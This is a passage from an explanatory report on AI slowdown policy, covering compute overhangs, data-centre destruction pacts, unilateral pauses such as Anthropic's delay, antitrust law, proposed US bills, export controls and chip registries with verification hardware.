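times faster. With b = 5, a 100-fold increase gives 5² = 25 and a 10,000-fold increase gives 5⁴ = 625. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The next table repeats the calculation with the AI Futures Project's range.

| Speed-up for each tenfold increase | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
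|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (central estimate) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are the least reliable, because they assume that the same factor applies four times in a row. One reader of Davidson's essay objects that some steps take time however much compute a developer has. Nobody can learn the result of a week-long experiment until the week is over. If such waiting makes up 5% of a one-year explosion, the explosion must take at least 18 days, and would last about 32 days in 2033 and 19 in 2040. Kokotajlo's guess for 2033 is about a month, so both estimates imply a loss of perhaps eleven months of warning.

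The overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies can still study new algorithms but must publish them, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. If the deal collapsed, developers could start using the forbidden algorithms immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Davidson fears this would make the pause unstable, because a country that expected a rival to start one might start its own first.

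Companies would probably have bought many of these chips without a slowdown too, but they would have used each new batch as it arrived, so AI would have improved gradually along with the supply of chips. A limit on software leaves a growing gap between what the chips could do and what companies are allowed to do with them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario points out that this gap also makes the unexpected discovery of a much better algorithm more dangerous, since the algorithm would matter more if there were many underused chips than if chips were scarce.

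The size of the overhang depends on how fast chips accumulate. If the world's compute only doubled over the whole slowdown, an explosion would be about 1.6 times faster by Davidson's rule, so one that would have taken a year would take about seven and a half months.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses this with a destruction clause, which lets each side destroy the data centres the other has built since signing. Each country would keep a reserve of chips not covered by the clause, roughly matching its share before the deal. If the deal failed, both would fall back on their reserves and neither would gain.

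Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an earlier form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Under it, states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Kokotajlo's team wants destroying data centres to be less likely to start a war, so it would put them far from the owner's cities. It also wants the destruction to be very expensive for whoever orders it, because a government might otherwise threaten it over a tariff.

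Davidson doubts that the destruction pact would work. Each side would have to detect a violation before the explosion ended, and he thinks a delay of several days could be too long. If an explosion takes 15 days, an inspector who visits once a month could easily arrive after it is over. Kokotajlo replies that under total research transparency the public, rival companies and other governments could watch live records of the work, so someone would notice almost immediately. A reader of Davidson's essay on Forethought thinks good enough monitoring of chips would solve most of the problems he raises. Both answers make the pact depend on other parts of the plan.

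Acting quickly would also be hard, especially with more than two powers involved. If Europe caught up with the leaders, China might be able to reach some European data centres that the United States could not. The United States would then have to trust China, its main rival, to stop an intelligence explosion in Europe.

Davidson worries most about whether a government would go through with it. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because the other would strike back. The same reasoning gives the wrong result here, because a country that caught its rival cheating would hesitate to destroy the rival's data centres if it expected to lose its own. Let L be what a country would lose by carrying out the threat, H the harm from a disastrous explosion, and p the chance that the explosion ends in disaster. If destruction removes the danger, the country should act when

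p·H > L, or p > L/H.

If losing its data centres would be 5% as bad as the disaster, a 5% risk of the disaster is enough for a government to act. If the loss would be 30% as bad, the government has to believe the risk is at least 30%. The loss grows as more of the economy comes to depend on AI, so governments would become less willing to act in the same years that an intelligence explosion became faster.

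Destroying data centres would not be enough, because the chip factories and robots that built them could quickly replace them. Plan A therefore confines the factories and robots to zones where the rival could destroy them too. Davidson concludes that carrying out this threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He expects companies to lobby hard against the plan, as Nvidia has done against export controls on its chips.

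China would have a further reason to hold back. In Plan A's projection for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's active compute and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the reserves and China has 8%. If both sides lost everything except their reserves, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. The reserves reassure Americans that they would keep their lead after a collapse, but also weaken China's reason to enforce the deal.

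Kokotajlo accepts that governments might not act. In an example he gave 80,000 Hours, a new American president favours AI, alignment has made real progress, and companies say they can now reach superintelligence safely. Other countries are unsure but think it will probably be fine, so they don't destroy anything. He considers even this much better than today's race, because people would have had years to examine the risks, and governments that saw a very high risk would have acted. But that protection depends on governments judging the risk correctly, and he says his greatest concern about the whole plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

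Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but governments would have to trust AI with weapons before finishing the research meant to show whether it is trustworthy. A false alarm could also destroy both economies.

Governments might well adopt the rest of Plan A without the destruction pact. Kokotajlo finds it very plausible that negotiations over who gets to destroy whose compute would fail. The coauthor who compared crude and careful slowdowns thinks that extra chips with no preparation for a breakdown could easily leave the world at greater risk than no slowdown. A limit on software may therefore be useful with the pact but harmful without it.

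### Is a faster explosion more dangerous?

Whether limits on training alone are better than nothing depends on how much the speed of an intelligence explosion matters. One reviewer who largely agrees with Plan A expects the danger to depend more on how well people understand alignment when the explosion begins than on how fast it goes. That understanding should grow during the slowdown, which would offset at least some of the harm from a faster explosion. The reviewer adds that an explosion need not go as fast as the chips allow, because both people and AIs would have some influence over its pace.

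Suppose that an intelligence explosion involves 20 major changes in how AI works, and each has a 5% chance of introducing a fatal flaw that nobody catches. The chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. People would have about 18 days to check each change if the explosion took a year, but only about 17 hours if it took two weeks.

Suppose the rush doubles the chance of missing a flaw, but several years of research have cut that chance by two-thirds. The chance of a fatal flaw at each step is then 3.3%, and the chance of getting through all the steps rises to 51%. If the research has cut it by only a quarter, the chance of a fatal flaw at each step is 7.5%, and the chance of getting through falls to 21%. The slowdown helps only if the research reduces the error rate by a larger factor than the rush increases it.

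A crude cap on AI training is more worrying when chips are also piling up. It slows safety experiments, so researchers learn less during the delay, while the chip overhang is as large as it would be under a careful plan. Anyone relying on new safety knowledge to make up for the faster progress that follows needs a slowdown that produces that knowledge.

Kokotajlo gives another reason to worry less about chips. He suspects that new kinds of AI create most of the misalignment risk, and that running larger versions of familiar systems adds only a little danger. If he is right, letting companies expand their data centres is safer than letting them invent new methods. This supports limiting software while the deal holds, but it offers little reassurance if the deal collapses, because developers would then use the extra chips to invent new methods very quickly.

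### Limiting chips instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then failed, developers would first have to build the chips, which takes time. The AI Futures Project writes in its list of open questions that a version of Plan A based mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with one.

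The difficulty is that software progress is hard to predict and easy to copy. One reader who replied to Davidson fears that someone would invent a new kind of AI that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning after its release. Covert projects could also get better methods more easily than chips. Davidson proposes tighter security and favoring algorithms that work well only with very large amounts of compute, so that a small secret project could do little with them. Companies would also have less compute for safety measures, and the economy would gain less from AI.

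Both sides appeal to reversibility. Kokotajlo's team prefers to limit software because nobody can uninvent an algorithm that turns out to be dangerous, whereas governments can in principle destroy or disconnect chips. Davidson replies that they would hardly ever want to. The world can build more chips later if it needs them, although that takes a while. But if there are already many chips, and governments find that they can't monitor them reliably or destroy them in time, enormously valuable property has to be given up. He therefore thinks governments should begin by limiting chips, and build more only if they learn that this is safer.

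Davidson's argument supports delaying chip building better than it supports letting software advance. A government that restricted both at first could still choose to allow either later, but growth would be slower and there would be less AI-assisted research on safety. Once it allowed software to advance, it would be relying on companies not to find the kind of method that Kokotajlo fears.

Software could also improve without new chips. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, three years of progress would achieve as much as a 27-fold increase in chips. That is well below Plan A's 100-fold increase over the same period, and the actual gain would probably be smaller still, because researchers use chips to test new algorithms. While a deal could keep chips idle, developers would use software improvements as they arrived, so people would see the effects before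 any collapse of the deal.

A freeze on new chips might also come too late to work alone. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies would have reached superintelligence in 2030 with the chips they had by then. If governments banned new data centres in 2029, companies would keep those chips and could still start an intelligence explosion. To prevent that, governments would have to stop the build-up earlier or restrict how companies use the chips they already own. By the project's central estimate, an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take one year would take six if companies lost 90% of their research compute. If a further tenfold cut slowed them by the same factor, it would take 36 years.

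A limit on chips is less likely than a limit on software to leave the world worse off if it fails, because its collapse would be tolerable even without a destruction pact. But it may achieve less while it lasts. Davidson leans only slightly towards starting with chips and is unsure which approach is safer.

### If the deal ends early

The Plan A team member's estimate, a 50% chance that a deal breaks down or degrades within ten years, is rough. The past agreements Alexander cites in *Introducing Plan A* range from the short-lived Iran deal to the American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades. The AI Futures Project lists this as a subject that needs more serious study, partly because its proposed deal is much larger than past agreements.

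If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance over ten years would mean about 6.7% a year. The next table compares this rate with Davidson's calculation, for a deal that begins in 2030 and has no working destruction pact.

| Start of | Chance that the deal has broken down or degraded | Growth in compute since 2030 | Length of a one-year explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 19% | about 100-fold | 15 days |
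| 2035 | 29% | about 1,000-fold | 3 days |
| 2040 | 50% | about 10,000-fold | 14 hours |

The harm comes before much of the benefit. By 2035 the world has had three of the four tenfold increases in compute, but under Plan A, AIs match the best human experts only in the mid-2030s, and only then can millions of them work on alignment. If the deal failed in 2033 or 2035, it would leave most of the overhang and little of the research that was supposed to justify it. Researchers would have learned something from several years of openness and slower progress, but far less than the plan depends on. The destruction pact is therefore needed most in the first few years, when governments would also be most willing to use it because their economies would depend less on AI.

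A plan that does harm if it ends early can still be a good bet. Suppose the chance of a great future is 20% without a slowdown, 95% if a well-run one lasts, and only 10% if it collapses. If c is the chance that it lasts, it beats doing nothing when

95c + 10(1 − c) > 20,

which requires c to be above about 12%. With an even chance of lasting, the expected value is 52.5%. For a crude cap worth 50% if it lasts, c must be above 25%, and an even chance gives 30%. These results depend heavily on the baseline. If the world had a 60% chance of a great future without any slowdown, the well-run plan would need a 59% chance of lasting, and the crude cap would never be worth adopting.

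Plan A's advantage over a halt is that it might finish before the deal falls apart. That advantage shrinks if alignment turns out to be very hard. Kokotajlo says the parties could extend the plan until they had a solution, but the extended plan would face the same danger of collapse as a halt.

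## Slowdowns that bind only some companies or countries

A slowdown may also be incomplete because some developers never join it. The US government might limit American companies while Chinese ones carry on, or one company might pause while its competitors keep training. A developer that slows down alone loses some of its lead. Whether this improves safety at all depends mainly on whether the slowdown ends before competitors catch up.

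### How a pause spends a lead

Suppose that without a pause, the leading developer would build dangerously capable AI in January 2028 and its only serious rival would do so eight months later. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagines an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds such AI quickly and 60% if a competitor does. By those figures, the risk of disaster is 20% if the leader builds it first and 40% if the rival does. Suppose also that each month of pause gives the leader's safety researchers time to cut the 20% risk by one percentage point.

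| Length of pause | Leader arrives | Who is first | Delay to the first dangerous AI | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2028 | Leader | None | 20% |
| 3 months | April 2028 | Leader | 3 months | 17% |
| 6 months | July 2028 | Leader | 6 months | 14% |
| 12 months | January 2029 | Rival | 8 months | 40% |

A developer that pauses for less time than its lead over its rival gains a month of safety work for every month of the pause. If it pauses for longer, its less careful rival takes the lead and builds dangerous AI in September anyway.

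This result depends on the leader being more careful than its rival. If both developers had a 20% risk, pausing for too long would hurt the leader's business but would not make the world less safe. It could make the world safer if the rival used safety research the leader published during the pause. Another commenter expects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the risk at possibly under 1% if Anthropic builds advanced AI first. If the head of every company thinks the world is safest when their own company is first, each has a reason to keep going, though they can't all be right.

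Nobody knows exactly how long a lead is, either. If it is equally likely to be anything from four to 12 months, the rival cannot arrive first during a four-month pause, which cuts the risk to 16%. A six-month pause leaves the risk at about 20%, because there is a one-in-four chance that the rival arrives first. Pausing for eight months, the average lead, raises the risk to 26%. A leader could safely pause for longer if it could see how close its rival was and restart in time.

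The rival's speed may change too. Developers who are behind can copy published methods or train their models on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). If half of the rival's progress came from copying, it would slow to half speed once there was nothing new to copy, and would need 16 months to cover the leader's eight-month lead. But a rival that sees a chance to win may try harder, as in the race models described earlier, while one that was racing mainly out of fear may ease off.

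A government can also slow its companies without stopping them. The limit on research compute that Kokotajlo favours might slow American companies by 25 to 50%. If China's pace did not change, an eight-month American lead would last 32 months with a 25% slowdown and 16 months with a 50% slowdown. The companies would lose eight months of progress in both cases, so a gentler slowdown only uses up the same lead over a longer period.

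StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as writing that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small by choosing well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, a one-sided slowdown can be useful but provide only a small part of the time needed.

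### Work that moves elsewhere

When one developer slows down, its customers and investors can leave, and researchers who want to work on the newest models can join a competitor. Economists have measured a similar problem, called carbon leakage, in climate policies that only some countries adopt. Leakage is the rise in emissions abroad that a cut at home causes, as a share of that cut. If one country emits 100 tonnes less and others emit 14 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 14% and world emissions still fall by 86 tonnes.

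*Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014), by Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion, pooled 25 studies, mostly simulations. Leakage typically ranged from 5 to 25% and averaged 14%. It averaged 6% when the country also charged for the carbon in its imports.

Studies of the effects of real policies disagree more. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had moved companies' emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014. Permits were cheap for much of that time, and governments gave many of them to exposed industries for free. *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) examined a cap on power plants in the northeastern United States and found that higher emissions from plants in nearby states offset roughly half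 of the cut. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimated that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but that their carbon footprints, which include imported goods, did not fall.

Leakage was high in the American case partly because electricity crosses state lines easily. AI researchers can move between companies in San Francisco almost as easily, but few could move to a Chinese company. A pause by one American company will therefore probably leak more than a nationwide slowdown.

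Leakage shortens the longest pause worth taking. If it made the rival in the example 14% faster, the rival would make up the leader's eight months in seven months, and at 50% faster, in just over five. The comparison with carbon makes a one-sided slowdown look better than it is. Emissions add up, so cutting them in one country helps unless leakage reaches 100%. But the date of the first dangerous AI depends on the fastest developer, so a pause longer than the lead fails even without leakage.

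Some staff and money may also move towards the company that slows down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and competitors copy them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in. He adds that a company that leads in order to set an example also draws others into racing towards superintelligence.

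### Anthropic's six-week delay

In an essay published on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial in such a close race. Using its own model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

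Six weeks is the delay to one training run, while two to three days is the delay to what the company is working towards. Anthropic's researchers will keep developing better methods with help from the models they already have, and the run will use what they have learned when it starts in January. They mostly lose the help that the new model would have given them. If it would have made their research 6% faster, for example, doing without it for 42 days would set them back about two and a half days. The forecasters' model is more complicated than this calculation.

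Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He would like a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to simulate such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Lifland did the same for earlier milestones.

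| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

A 14-day wait therefore slows progress far more than a six-week delay to one run, because it applies to each new model and the lost time adds up as AI does more of the research. The effect is still small, because researchers can go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's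 model, to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Amodei's first essay on the subject hoped for an extra year or two, and by Gould and Bostock's figures even a 60-day wait would provide about four months.

Four months is also roughly the gap between the leading American companies. Anthropic could probably adopt the 14-day wait alone and stay ahead, but it might lose its lead if it adopted the 60-day wait and its competitors didn't.

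Delaying a new model's internal deployment also has a technical advantage over delaying its training. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that if developers postpone training, improved algorithms accumulate and the next run makes a larger jump. annawang proposes that companies could continue training but, for a set number of days, could use each version of a model only for safety tests. The period might be 10 days at first and later up to 90. Before it began, the company would have to send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of that version, so that the auditor could check that the company had not swapped in a different model.

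Although the six-week delay hardly slows AI, it may have been worthwhile. Suppose there is a 30% chance that spies will steal a model's weights and wipe out an eight-month lead. If six weeks of security work cut that chance to 10%, the company would save an average of 1.6 months of its lead and lose two or three days. The delay also gave Anthropic more time for alignment. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice for a longer one.

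Outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up. Another commenter wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replies that faking a pause would be egregious after such a public announcement, and that someone would probably blow the whistle. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors pull their money from a company as soon as it announces a short delay.

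### Why companies don't pause together

Many people inside AI companies want a way to slow down that doesn't require one company to go first. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

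The statement calls for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown now. This is a smaller request, and people who disagree about the danger can sign it. One signatory commented that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that implementing it badly could make things worse.

A joint pause would allow much more time than a pause by one company. A company that pauses alone can use only its lead of a few months over its nearest competitor. If all the leading American companies paused together, they could use their lead of six to 12 months over China.

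American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back a product is a typical example. Courts can fine a company up to $100 million and imprison the individuals involved for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

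Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that it was right to forbid competitive bidding because bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court answered that anyone who thinks competition is dangerous should take the argument to Congress. Judges also have reason to be suspicious of agreements to go slowly. In 1969, the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. A pact to delay AI would resemble the carmakers' alleged agreement in form, even though it would be meant to protect the public.

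There are several legal ways around the problem. One company may pause on its own and another may follow, as long as they have no agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that this can sometimes be enough, if each company can quickly see that the other has stopped. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all, as the staff statement's signatories in effect did. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements that give participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate pandemic supplies. A mandatory limit would be simpler, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

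### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals that could provide such a limit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

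| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or public use |
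| Limit on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator chooses to set one |
| Limits on other countries' developers | No | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act includes transparency requirements and some enforcement. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which would have required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers. The revised bill would give outsiders more information about the companies but would not limit how fast they advance. It also falls short of the minimum conditions in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a checklist from the policy group ARI that calls for mandatory safety standards set by the government.

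The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, has stronger enforcement because developers would need a licence to release a model. But the licence applies only at release, which weakens the Act as a slowdown. A company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research while it waited for approval, and an intelligence explosion could begin that way. If approval took long enough, the public and most regulators would also have less experience of what the newest models could do.

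The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a slowdown plan. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. The regulator could set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to AI development, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It could presumably also use these powers to impose a long waiting period or a cap on research compute. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

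The SAFE AI Act would bind only companies within reach of American law. None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, includes a chip registry, public research or an agreement with China. Under the act, a regulator could therefore use up America's lead by slowing these companies, but could not extend it.

The other difficulty is that most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, although the government could order emergency halts almost at once. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can fully replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If these forecasts are right, the act's limits on pace would start after the period when they are most needed.

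Even without these bills, ARI points out, Washington has had an informal licensing system since June, when officials limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. A weak law could therefore be worse than none if it replaced stronger powers that the government already uses. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes this objection to a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim argues that the bill might have made it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model, and might have closed off stronger regulation later.

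A weak federal law could also do harm by cancelling stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. The three current proposals avoid this. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Amodei also says in his essay that states should be free to go further in most areas.

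A domestic pause might help bring about an international one. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down, as in Plan B. In the worked example, four months of failed talks would still leave half of the eight-month lead. But the months used for talks would not be available later for safety research, which may be more productive as AI approaches human level.

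### Export controls

The United States can also lengthen its lead by slowing China. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. If the controls slowed Chinese developers by a quarter, they would need almost 11 months to cover an eight-month lead, which would give American companies nearly three more months to pause safely. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests the controls have some effect.

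A longer lead over China doesn't make American companies slow down, however, because those that are a few months apart will keep racing one another. Export controls therefore work best alongside a domestic limit, which would let companies use the extra months for safety research. Without a domestic limit, the controls mainly make it more likely that an American company wins.

The controls may also make a later agreement harder to check, because smuggled chips are hard to find. Scher and colleagues' low estimate of smuggling is 100,000 H100s. Running together at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in their draft treaty in under three hours. Smuggling was still a concern in December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China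 through the company Megaspeed, and that Huang said he had been unaware of it.

China has also responded by building up its own chip industry. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which surprised many American officials, and the next year the Chinese government started a 344-billion-yuan (about $47 billion) chip investment fund. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so the controls are not the only cause, but they gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Almost all advanced chips now come from a few companies that inspectors can watch, which is one of the main advantages of a verified deal. A larger Chinese chip industry would weaken that advantage.

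Whether export controls help therefore depends on what follows them. They are useful if the United States plans to slow down alone for a year or less, because a new chip industry takes much longer than that to catch up. Their value is more doubtful if the aim is a deal that lasts until 2040, because that deal would have to cover Chinese chip factories and every smuggled chip. The controls might still help bring China to such a deal, since Washington could offer to relax them in return, but Chinese leaders might instead see them as proof that the United States wants to win.

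Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. That could reduce smuggling and help inspectors prepare for a later agreement, so the bill avoids a main drawback of controls that only forbid sales.

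## Chip registries and monitoring set up before an agreement

Before anyone agrees to slow down, a government can check where exported chips end up, keep a registry of AI chips, test equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models, pay for research on verification, hire experts and talk to its rivals. Marsh argues that such preparation makes an agreement more likely and has few bad side effects if no agreement follows. The second claim is weaker than the first, because equipment that can check compliance with a treaty can also help a government win a race or watch its own citizens.

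### The case for starting early

Marsh thinks that once AI begins to speed up its own development, racing would probably end in an AI takeover, while sabotaging rivals would gain much less time than a deal and might start a world war. That leaves a deal, but the United States and China cannot sign one yet because neither can check that the other is obeying it.

Waiting makes a deal harder to check because China is building its own chip industry and inspectors will have far more chips to find. Plan A estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of the chips. If that rate stays the same but the world's stock grows tenfold before they start, the missing 1.5% will contain ten times as much compute.

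Growth in compute, however, helps a registry that opens early. Suppose the world's compute grows fivefold a year, as Plan A projects for the early 2030s, and officials record every new chip from the day the registry opens. Chips bought before that day would make up 20% of total compute after one year, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. A registry that opened on the day of signing would start with none of the existing chips recorded.

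The calculation assumes that the registry covers every manufacturer. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese factories therefore make only 1 to 2% of the two countries' total, and the sales records of American chip companies would cover nearly all the rest. The share covered by those records will fall as China's industry grows, which supports Marsh's view that governments should start soon.

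### Counting the chips

A chip registry lists the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain performance level. Marsh thinks the United States could start one on its own. Intelligence agencies can look for large data centres, which give off a lot of heat, and the Defense Production Act probably lets officials demand records from American owners. The two governments could later compare their registries. IFP would add satellite images and supply-chain records, and compares this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material.

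American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to identify their customers and certify how well those customers guard the chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay by Alexander. Alexander guesses that all of Plan A's chip rules would raise prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, so a 3% increase would cancel about one month of that decline.

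Even without an agreement, a registry would help officials find smuggled chips and estimate how much compute a rival has. Harack and colleagues argue that strict governance of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful. But a registry doesn't slow AI development, and it can't show what the chips are doing.

### Data centres that can only run models

AI companies would fight a deal if the only way to be sure that a data centre isn't training a model were to unplug it, because they would lose their main source of income. Marsh therefore wants public money for equipment that lets a data centre keep serving customers with approved models but prevents it from training new ones. Engineers would first try the equipment in small data centres. The law could then require new data centres to be designed for quick conversion, and the government would train a few thousand vetted installers and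 auditors.

One method is to restrict the cabling between chips, as the draft agreement would. Racks that train a large model must keep exchanging updates to its weights, whereas a rack that runs a finished model mostly receives questions and sends answers. Inspectors could therefore remove the fastest cables and limit the speed of the rest. An update to a trillion weights is about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so a rack limited to 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to send it. The limit is weaker if developers can compress their updates, since a hundredfold compression would cut the time to 17 minutes.

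*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a more precise check. Devices called network taps copy the traffic between the chips. The data centre's operator keeps the copy, and the inspectors receive only a digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The inspectors later choose records at random. Isolated computers rerun the work and disclose only what both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the data centre used an approved model.

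Random checks can be enough because a large training run consists of a great many steps. If inspectors check a fraction q of all the work, and n pieces of it are forbidden, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If inspectors check one piece in a thousand, they have a 10% chance of catching an operator who cheats 100 times and a 99% chance of catching one who cheats 5,000 times. An operator who wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid getting caught even once.

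Honest work can fail the check, for example when a stray cosmic ray changes a number in a computer's memory. If inspectors examined five million pieces of work a day and one in a million failed by accident, they would have five false alarms a day. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks, or cheats could blame every violation on a malfunction.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps inside a data centre would add about 0.2 to 1.5% to its upfront cost, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion data centre. The aim is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

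If no agreement follows, companies would have little reason to install monitoring unless a domestic law required it. American regulators could use the monitoring to enforce the limit on research compute that Kokotajlo favours, since they would need to distinguish customers' work from research and training.

### How ready the technology is

IFP reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on verifying how others use AI chips, even by some optimistic counts. Most of the promising ideas do not yet have a working prototype. The proposal for a system with network taps is a draft and includes a request for experts to find its mistakes. One of its open questions is how much secret training would be enough to defeat a treaty.

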